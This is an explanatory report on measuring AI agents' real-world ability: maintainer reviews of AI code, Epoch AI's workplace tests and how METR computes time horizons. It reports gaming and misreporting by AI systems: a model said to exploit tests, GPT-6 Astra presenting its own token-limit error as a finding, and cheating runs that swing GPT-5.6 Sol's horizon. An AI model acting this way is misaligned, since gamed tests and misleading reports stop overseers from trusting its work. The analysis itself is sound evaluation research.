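METR had made a smaller comparison in August 2025, using its own staff as reviewers. According to METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed tests written by the projects' maintainers on 38% of the tasks, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. The reviewers checked a subset of the model's changes for any problem that would prevent a merge and found that none was ready to merge as it stood.

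That study covered one model and 18 tasks. When *METR Research Update* was posted on the forum LessWrong, one commenter advised against taking the exact numbers seriously. Another asked for a repeat with Claude Opus 4.1 or GPT-5, saying Claude 3.7 Sonnet was notorious for ignoring what users wanted and exploiting tests.

The 2026 study included GPT-5 and three other models besides Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and maintainers accepted some of the changes. But the tasks were much smaller, with human fixes averaging about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 study. The improvement from no acceptable changes to about 39% therefore can't be attributed to better models alone. Reviewers have more to object to in a long change, so the short fixes in SWE-bench Verified may make agents look more useful than they would be on larger jobs.

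### Maintainers' standards in late 2026

The newest model in METR's maintainer study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was more than a year old by December 2026. The closest equivalent for current models is FrontierCode. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the highest score in Anthropic's November launch table. This means the model met every essential requirement for merging on between 49% and 70% of the tasks.

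FrontierCode can grade thousands of attempts automatically because maintainers write its requirements in advance. The grading can go wrong if an agent solves the task in a way the maintainer did not foresee, or if the grading model misreads the code.

Cognition has each task's author try to fool the grading. The author is a good judge of what the project needs but may overlook the same possibilities when trying to fool the grading as when writing it. A stronger check would be to show real submissions to other maintainers, without the automatic grades, and measure how often their judgments match those grades.

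Even then, agreement would not be perfect. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the fixes their own projects had merged, so a requirement one maintainer considers essential may matter little to another. FrontierCode's standard may also be stricter than the projects' usual practice, since most of its reference solutions differ from the change the project originally merged.

The 49.1% would therefore be easier to interpret if we knew how human programmers did on the same tasks. Suppose their changes met every essential requirement 68% of the time, the rate at which METR's maintainers accepted human fixes. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of 49–70% would then be between 72% of the human rate and slightly above it. If people nearly always succeeded, the model would be well behind them.

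### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested this more broadly by giving models tasks that its employees do. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities.

An October round of the project shows what such a test involves. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas:

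- designing graphics
- writing short research reports
- building interactive data tools
- researching AI data centres
- planning research projects

Each of six models received its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Epoch AI graded the work by hand, using lists of requirements it would also apply to an employee's work.

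*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A manager would still have rejected each piece of work or sent it back for revision, so the score does not mean that the models completed 65% of the tasks or that Epoch AI could hand over 65% of its work. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements. They could suggest promising research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

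In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In a design task, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style, while a human designer's version was simple.

Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, though the open-weight models struggled even with these tasks. The overall result is therefore a poor measure of how well the leading models write code. It is more relevant to claims that a model can take over a whole job, because a programmer also has to decide what to build and judge whether the results make sense.

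Eleven tasks from one organisation are too few to rank models that score close together. Employees may also be strict when they grade a model that could replace them. But Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. In an earlier attempt by one of Epoch AI's researchers in February, AI failed every task.

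As with FrontierCode, it would help to know how people score. If an employee's first draft typically met 85% of the requirements, 65% would look less bad than it does compared with a perfect score.

### Whether feedback would close the gap

All of these tests judge the agent's first submission. In ordinary use, a programmer can tell the agent what is wrong and ask for another version, so a rejected first attempt may still save time. METR makes this point about its own study and does not claim the agents could not write acceptable code. It thinks better instructions could prevent many of the problems with quality and project conventions.

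The human fixes had often benefited from feedback. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that changes to open-source projects often result from long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. Even the two-line fix for Django's username bug went through a discussion about what its tests should cover. METR was therefore comparing the agents' first drafts with code that people may have revised several times.

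How much feedback would help depends on how much work the rejected changes still needed. The maintainers' estimates of progress give some idea. If every change they accepted was at least 80% of the way to being ready, METR's averages imply roughly the following:

| Maintainers' judgement | AI-written changes that passed the tests | Human fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 39% | 68% |
| Turned down, but at least 80% ready | 19% | 17% |
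| Less than 80% ready | 42% | 15% |

About a fifth of the passing AI-written changes were nearly ready, and a short comment might have been enough to fix them. But human fixes fell into this group almost as often. The main difference between agents and people is in the last row, where the maintainers thought 42% of the AI-written changes needed more substantial work.

Agents might still be able to do that work quickly once someone explains the problem. The study did not test this, since no agent received the maintainers' comments. Newer models may also need less help, especially when given a project's guidelines at the start, as in FrontierCode.

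Someone also has to notice a mistake before they can give feedback on it. A designer can easily see that a chart is cluttered, but GPT-6 Astra's error with the token limit would have been easy to miss in a confidently worded report. Hong and colleagues say that a person still has to evaluate such work and fix each mistake, which takes up some of the time the model saves.

The objection therefore matters more for some uses than others. A programmer who reviews every change anyway may find an agent very useful even if most of its first drafts need revision. But a company that wants agents to work unsupervised has to rely on their first submissions, and for that use the share of passed tests overstates how much of the work is finished.

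METR suggests comparing how long agents and people take to produce a finished change, including rounds of review. Such a study would also need to count the maintainers' time, because an agent that works quickly but needs five reviews could take more of a project's time overall than a slower programmer who needs one.

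## How a time horizon is calculated

METR's time horizons are also based on how long tasks take people. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs an agent on the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure. METR has since changed the tasks and corrected the calculation, so the same model can have several published horizons.

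### Choosing the tasks

The original suite of March 2025 had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. RE-Bench supplied seven research problems in machine learning, all rated at eight hours. The other 66, called SWAA, are single steps that take between one and 30 seconds. METR added them to measure models from before 2023, which could do very little of the longer work.

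Five tasks from the suite show the range:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the file that contains a list of computer commands from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a mistake in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
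| 8 hours | Rewrite parts of a tool for testing trading strategies to run on a graphics processor, aiming for a 30-fold speed-up |

Each task has to be self-contained, with instructions that someone new to the project can follow and a result that a program can grade. It also has to be one piece of work. METR explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one in an hour. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

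METR keeps most of the tasks private to limit contamination. In the suite it introduced in January 2026, 34 of the 228 tasks were public, including all five that remained from RE-Bench.

### Timing people

METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience to attempt the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible. For the original suite, METR collected more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

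A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. METR multiplies the n times together and takes the nth root. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. The geometric mean reduces the effect of one very slow person and suits the rest of the method, which works with ratios between times.

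Failed attempts don't count towards a task's length, although people failed 272 of their 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. If someone gives up after six hours, the task may well be longer than the times from successful attempts suggest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that accounting for failures would raise models' horizons by 28–47%.

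METR has no successful human attempt for some tasks, either because nobody tried or because everyone failed. A researcher then estimates how long a human would take, sometimes with an expert's advice. METR used such estimates for 21 tasks in the original suite.

In a March research note, METR (2026) measured how imprecise these times are. It compared the times of successful attempts at the same task, and checked researchers' estimates against the times people later achieved. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of the task's underlying length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. Averaging several attempts reduces the error, but many tasks have only one or two.

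The times also depend on how well people know the software. When METR had contractors work on problems from its own repositories, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. At those ratios, a task that METR rates at two hours might take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. The agents did about as well on these problems as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer.

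### Running the agent

METR first tries the model on a small practice set. It chooses a scaffold, which may be a general-purpose one or a developer's product such as Codex, and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a separate test set, with limits on tokens and time. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task.

The calculation needs a pass or a fail for every run, but some tasks produce a score, such as how much faster a program has become. METR counts a run as a pass if its score meets a threshold that represents human performance. For HCAST tasks, the threshold is the target that METR gave the people it timed. For RE-Bench, it is the average score of professionals who worked for seven to nine hours.

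METR then looks for cheating. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people review the flagged runs and change the results where necessary. METR also checks whether the agent had enough tokens to finish. In theory the runs take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks because equipment fails and some tasks need repairs.

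### Fitting the curve

An agent usually passes nearly all the very short tasks and fails more often as tasks get longer. METR describes this decline with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs from almost certain success to almost certain failure:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × log₂(h / t)))

In this formula, p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task and h is the 50% time horizon. The logarithm is the number of times t must double to reach h. The slope s determines how quickly p falls as t doubles. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is one half. METR writes the same curve with natural logarithms, which changes the value of s but not the predictions.

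Because the formula counts doublings, difficulty in the formula rises as much between one-hour and two-hour tasks as between ten-hour and twenty-hour tasks. This is a simplification. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes.

GPT-5's results from August 2025 show how the formula works. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported from METR's evaluation. Those two numbers are enough to recover the slope and predict the chance of success on a longer task:

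- Doublings from 25 to 137 minutes: log₂(137 / 25) ≈ 2.454
- At 80% success, e^(−s × 2.454) must equal 1/4, so s = ln 4 / 2.454 ≈ 0.565
- Doublings from 137 minutes to eight hours: log₂(480 / 137) ≈ 1.81
- Predicted success on an eight-hour task: 1 / (1 + e^(0.565 × 1.81)) ≈ 26%

The same curve predicts a 66% success rate for a one-hour task and 9% for a 40-hour task. The 40-hour figure is an extrapolation, because METR's suite at the time had no tasks longer than about 30 hours.

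Two models with the same 50% horizon can differ in reliability. If GPT-5's slope had been 1 instead of 0.565, its 80% horizon would have been about 52 minutes, roughly double the actual figure. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

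To find h and s for a model, METR looks for the values that make its actual results most probable. It does this by making the following total as large as possible:

sum over all tasks of w × [S × ln(p) + (1 − S) × ln(1 − p)]

S is the share of runs the agent passed on a task, p is the share the curve predicts, and w is the task's weight. The total is low when the curve confidently predicts success on tasks the agent failed, or failure on tasks it passed. METR fits a separate curve to each model's results, so adding a new model does not change the horizons of older ones.

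The weights prevent groups of similar tasks from dominating the result. The tasks belong to about 80 families of one to 20 tasks each, and a task's weight is 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. Each task in a family of 16 therefore has a weight of 1/4, and the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

### What the hours mean

GPT-5's 137 minutes refer to how long people take to do the tasks, not how long the agent takes. METR says agents are faster largely because they take fewer steps, since they can often write a piece of code in one go and need to look up less. METR doesn't publish the agents' times because they vary with the scaffold and the company that runs the model.

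The length of an agent's run cannot be converted into a time horizon. An agent that runs for 30 hours might be doing a job that would take a person three hours or three months. METR calculates a horizon from human completion times and the agent's success rate across many tasks, which a single long run does not provide.

In a January 2026 note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of continuous human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. The 50% is the chance of completing a task, not the share of the work that the agent does. The description applies only to tasks like those in the suite, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to be very different. An agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do a programmer's work for a day, because an employee knows the project, deals with colleagues and has goals that no program can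 check.

### Error bars and the trend

A different set of tasks would have given a different horizon. METR estimates how different with a method called bootstrapping, which reuses the data it already has:

1. Draw task families at random from the suite, allowing the same family to come up more than once.
2. Draw tasks from each chosen family, and runs from each chosen task, in the same way.
3. Recalculate the weights and fit the curve to this new set of results.
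4. Repeat this many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the horizons.

Time-horizon estimates have wide confidence intervals. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR originally reported 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The January note's author admitted having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The interval is also calculated as if the human times were exact, and ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in those times widened models' intervals by 14%.

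METR has more confidence in the trend across models than in any single horizon. If the suite contains unusually difficult tasks, every model's horizon will be too short. If they are all too short by the same factor, the number of doublings from one model to the next stays the same.

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons of 12 leading models, plotted against release date. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. For the 80% horizon, the doubling time was 204 days.

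Comparing the earliest and latest models gives a rough check on this result. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. That is nearly 12 doublings in a little over six years, or one about every 190 days. This rate is slightly faster than the fitted line's because o3 was above the line. The researchers took o3's position as a possible sign that progress had sped up since 2024.

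### Changes to the tasks and the calculation

By the end of 2025, the suite had too few tasks that were difficult for the best models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, added 73 tasks from HCAST and removed 15 others. METR also revised 53 tasks, changing the human time for 26 of them. It had found that some descriptions were confusing, some tasks were easy to cheat on and some grading programs contained errors.

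| | March 2025 suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| From HCAST | 97 | 157 |
| From RE-Bench | 7 | 5 |
| From SWAA | 66 | 66 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

METR did not rerun its oldest models on the new suite, so the 197-day figure is based on those models' earlier horizons and new horizons for later models. The figure for the March 2025 suite is 196 days, rather than the original paper's 207, because METR calculated it after measuring more models.

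The additional long tasks made estimates for the best models more precise. The upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon on the old suite to 2.3 times on the new one. But only five of the 31 longest tasks had measured human times, so the results also depended on how accurately researchers had guessed the times for the other 26.

Changing the tasks also changed the measured horizons of unchanged models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The trend since 2023 became steeper because recent models' horizons rose and old models' horizons fell. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. If a forecaster compares GPT-5's old horizon with a newer model's horizon on the new suite, some of the apparent progress will therefore come only from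 the change of tasks.

At the same time, METR replaced Vivaria, its own software for running tests, with Inspect, which the British AI Security Institute developed. GPT-4o and o3 had done somewhat better in Vivaria than in Inspect on the old tasks, but the three models METR tried in both systems on the new suite had almost the same horizons in each. The switch therefore explains little of the overall change.

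On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its software had applied regularisation, a penalty that grew with the slope, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, so its curve reaches 50% near the longest task lengths, where there is little data. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the mistake made strong models' 50% horizons too long. It tended to make the horizons of weak models, which fail most tasks, too short.

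METR's correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. GPT-5's 214-minute figure predates the correction. The mistake had also generally made 80% horizons too short, so fixing it could lower a model's 50% horizon while raising its 80% horizon.

The next large change came on November 20, 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results from METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR's February progress report (2026) had noted that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less. The November update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

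Some of the open-ended tasks need human graders. In one, a model designs a new AI evaluation, and METR's researchers judge whether the evaluation would be useful to them. In another, models score philosophical arguments, and METR compares their performance with people's. The logistic curve requires a pass or a fail, so METR must decide what counts as success before these tasks can contribute to a time horizon.

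Longer tasks also make human timing much more expensive, since three people attempting a 40-hour task would need a total of three working weeks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If they are as rough as METR's earlier estimates, a task rated at 40 hours could easily take a person anywhere from 10 to 160 hours.

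## What time horizons can and cannot show

METR's 2026 time horizons were its longest and least precise. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, set the first record of the year. METR initially estimated the model's 50% horizon at about 14.5 hours, as Aigazine reported. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, the last model on the original chart, METR gave only a minimum of 16 hours.

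| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, first estimate | 14.5 hours | 6 to 98 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

In mid-January, Cotra expected the best model at the end of 2026 to have a time horizon of about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. Seven weeks later, Opus 4.6 was already halfway to 24 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called the forecast much too conservative.

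In November, METR published results from its new suite of longer tasks. According to Faisal, who cites The Information, GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the best models' horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On the previous suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days (4.3 months). A working week is about 40 hours, at the upper end of Cotra's range. But the new suite has different tasks, and most of its human completion times are estimates, so the change of suite may explain some of the jump from 16 hours to 40.

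### Too few long tasks

A time horizon has no upper limit, so a model that saturates the tasks gets an uncertain estimate rather than a score near the maximum. Only five of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 took people 16 hours or more, and none took more than 30. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, METR has little evidence of the task length at which the model's success rate would fall to half.

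Opus 4.6 was already close to that point. Cotra counted 19 tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

A simplified calculation shows how much a single long task can matter. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was 12 hours and its 80% horizon about 1 hour 10 minutes, which gives its curve a slope s of about 0.41. Suppose that the slope stays the same and that five 16-hour tasks alone determine where the curve lies. If the model passes a share p of them, its horizon is 16 × 2^(ln(p / (1 − p)) / s) hours:

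- Two of the five passed: about 8 hours
- Three passed: about 32 hours
- Four passed: about 165 hours

METR's actual fit uses every task, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. When METR left out the 34 public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from a few machine-learning problems in RE-Bench. On four of them, Opus 4.6 passed 86–100% of its attempts, while the older Opus 4.5 had passed 0–50%.

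Failures on very easy tasks can also distort the result. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there flatten the curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon as METR's curve-fitting mistake had done.

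METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the results. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit used the same slope for every model. It gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, well inside METR's published interval.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

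With GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended mainly on how METR treated cheating. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

- Cheating counts as failure, METR's usual rule: 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours
- METR drops the cheating runs: 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours
- Cheating counts as success: more than 270 hours

The second interval is so wide because dropping the runs removed all the data for several long tasks. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

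METR did not endorse any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The lowest would place GPT-5.6 Sol slightly behind Opus 4.6, an older model, and the highest is far beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks.

METR had no reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it used the long-term trend and OpenAI's own benchmark scores to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The trend is weak evidence for this conclusion because such an assessment should detect a model that has jumped far ahead of the trend.

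### Uncertain human times

Critics object that the hours on METR's chart rest on very few human attempts. According to Fithian and Drew Nguyen's October re-analysis of the data, METR had no usable human time for 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and used an expert's estimate instead. Such estimates are more common for the long tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

METR largely accepts this criticism and has tried to measure its effect. When estimates are noisy, the longest ratings are likely to include many overestimates. A model then gets too much credit for passing a "20-hour" task that really takes eight hours. METR first tested this by lowering every rating above eight hours to eight. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by only 10–15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few greatly overestimated tasks can't explain the long horizons.

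In its second test, METR added more random error to the human times, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizons with no error. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, or to 5 hours 20 minutes on the private tasks alone. The method is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

ErnestScribbler found that another correction, accounting for people's failed attempts, would lengthen horizons instead. The two corrections may partly cancel out, but neither is known precisely enough to tell which is larger.

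In a check published on November 29, ErnestScribbler also tested how horizons would change if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. An error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could then be as short as about 5 hours or as long as about 28.

Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias, that METR assigned harder tasks to more skilled people, and has asked METR for the data. If it did, long tasks would have ratings that are too short compared with easy tasks, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows.

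### Tasks that a developer could target

The suite is small enough that a developer might raise a model's horizon by training it for particular kinds of tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by the pseudonymous shash42, suggests that a model's horizon could rise if it were trained on cybersecurity exercises, or if it succeeded on a few of the longest tasks through luck or overfitting. Something similar to the second case happened with Opus 4.6 and RE-Bench two months later.

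METR asked Anthropic about those results, and Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks. METR also ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 was also good at similar problems elsewhere, where the aim is to make a program faster or a model more accurate. METR concluded that the scores were probably genuine and that the episode mainly showed how much a few tasks can matter.

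Keeping most tasks private protects against memorisation but not against training on similar work. A developer could train a model on thousands of cybersecurity tasks like METR's without seeing METR's own. Such training may well produce real skill, but the time horizon would then overstate how much the model had improved at software work in general.

METR considers the choice of tasks its largest source of uncertainty. Its confidence intervals show how much the result might change with other tasks of the same kinds, often by a factor of two in each direction. They do not cover the possibility that those kinds of tasks are a poor sample of real work.

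The post by shash42 also argues that the straight line on METR's chart comes largely from the logistic formula, since plain accuracy on the HCAST tasks is enough to predict it. This is a good reason not to treat the horizon as separate evidence from the pass rates behind it. But the formula does not force horizons to grow exponentially over time because, as Fithian and Nguyen point out, the fit doesn't use the models' release dates.

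### Messier work

The tasks in the suite have clear instructions and results that a program can check, while much real work has neither. Kwa and colleagues addressed this in the original paper by rating the longer tasks for "messiness", such as unclear goals or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on both kinds. This supports the upward trend in time horizons more than their specific lengths in hours, and even the messier tasks were tidier than most jobs.

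Time horizons may not work at all in some fields, because they are useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Fithian and Nguyen cite a METR study in which the time people needed poorly predicted whether models could answer questions about videos, and a 2026 study in which Mertens and colleagues found a similarly weak relationship across many kinds of office work. If a model's success rate barely changes with task length, the length at which it crosses 50% has little meaning, since a slightly higher success rate could move that point by hours or days.

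Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's time-horizon chart with records from inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the horizon expected from METR's trend was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its employees' work. METR had not measured the expected horizon, which was extrapolated from a different index of AI capabilities. Naam also credits METR with recognising the gap and trying to close it. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against using time horizons to forecast performance in ordinary offices than against METR's measurement of its own tasks.

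### Success half the time

Critics often call the 50% threshold too generous, because few employers would keep a programmer who failed half of all assignments. METR chose 50% because it is the easiest point to estimate. Its 80% horizons are much shorter, at a little over an hour for Opus 4.6.

As GPT-5's results showed, a model solves some tasks near its 50% horizon every time and fails others every time. Fithian and Nguyen found that all of a model's attempts at the same task had the same result 83% of the time. The figure would be about 60% if attempts were independent and the fitted curve gave the right odds for each task.

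This makes the 50% figure more useful than it sounds for someone who has many similar tasks and can find out which ones the model handles. The figure is less reassuring for someone with a single new task, because the task's length alone doesn't show whether the model can solve it. Retrying after a failure also helps less than it would if the attempts were independent.

The 80% horizon comes from a curve that METR fits to each model using only two numbers, so it is not a fully separate measurement. If a model starts to pass more very long tasks, the best-fitting curve may become flatter, which lowers the predicted success rate on short tasks. The 80% horizon can then fall even though the model has not become worse at anything. METR says the 80% figure began as something of an afterthought and that a more flexible curve would be better.

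In a February post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss argued that METR's 80% horizons were wrong by about a factor of ten. METR's tests in March found that reasonable alternative curves at most doubled recent models' 80% horizons, and that correcting for errors in the human times might add another 20%. Both changes would make the models look more reliable at short tasks than they do on METR's chart.

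### Whether every doubling is equally hard

On METR's chart, each doubling has the same height, so an increase from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian and Nguyen used METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks to test whether these increases are equally difficult for AI.

The researchers used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker at the same time. They treated the tasks as questions and the models as test-takers, and replaced METR's straight-line relationship between doublings and difficulty with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data.

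The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. The step from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

To check whether the extra flexibility was worthwhile, the researchers tested each version's predictions on task families it had not been fitted to. The new versions did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy, though most differences for individual models could be due to chance. The improvement came mainly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period. Some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's original confidence intervals.

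For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the re-analysis hardly changes the 2026 figures, but it matters more for future ones. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily for tasks longer than 30 hours, and it could level off again. If tasks that take a person one week are about as hard for AI as tasks that take four weeks, horizons could quadruple with little real improvement. If difficulty instead rises steeply, a model could improve a lot while its horizon barely moves. METR's November results depend on tasks in this range.

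### The trend, the ranking and the hours

The rapid growth in horizons is well established for software tasks that a program can grade. It holds under different curves, human times and treatments of failed attempts. Fithian and Nguyen criticise the straight-line assumption but do not dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's ability without converting it to hours, the rescaled results matched METR's chart almost perfectly.

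The doubling times since 2019 from METR's two earlier suites differ by only a day, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the suites share 155 tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which analyses the individual runs in both suites, warns that the two are not independent replications.

A well-established trend in past time horizons does not show how they will grow in the future. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves that matched the past data about equally well but made very different predictions. Even two exponential curves soon diverge if their doubling times differ. A 40-hour time horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would reach about 400 hours, or ten working weeks, after a year. If it doubled every seven months, the rate in METR's original paper, it would reach about 130 hours, or just over three working weeks.

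Rankings are reliable only when the models' time horizons are far apart. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of several hours, and no reasonable change to the method would reverse that order. The confidence intervals for the leading models of 2026 overlap almost completely. METR calculates each interval separately, but the models attempt the same tasks, so comparing their results task by task would probably distinguish some of the models. That comparison would not settle where GPT-5.6 Sol ranks, because it is behind Opus 4.6 or far ahead of Mythos Preview depending on how METR counts cheating.

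The exact hours are the least reliable part of a time-horizon estimate. For Opus 4.6, METR's published figures and reasonable alternatives range from about 5 to 14.5 hours, and that range doesn't account for chance in which tasks were in the suite. METR also calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for a task's difficulty for a model. The published minutes therefore add no useful precision, and someone who needs a number could reasonably say that in early 2026 the best models succeeded about half the time at well-specified software tasks that take a newcomer roughly a working day.

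### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November report also covers work that no program can grade, and the models did much worse on it. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's researchers considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The difference may come from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and learns from those that succeed. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer immediately. A researcher who chooses a new direction may not know for months whether the choice was good, and experts may still disagree then. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI progress, was not surprised by the models' results and welcomed the new tasks.

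Models seem to be improving at designing evaluations. METR rated recent ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas it rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The recent rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the evaluations was useful, unless the bar was lower than the one METR would use in its own research.

Ratings like these also can't show how fast models are improving. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be compared in size with a doubling of a time horizon, and a few graders with different standards could change the result. Matt Putz, who contributed to the report by Kinniment and colleagues, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. The report's title describes the relevant abilities as both "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

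## Claims that an agent worked for hours or days

METR estimates a time horizon from an agent's results on many tasks. A developer who announces that an agent worked for 30 hours or a week usually describes one project, and the elapsed time may be the only number in the announcement.

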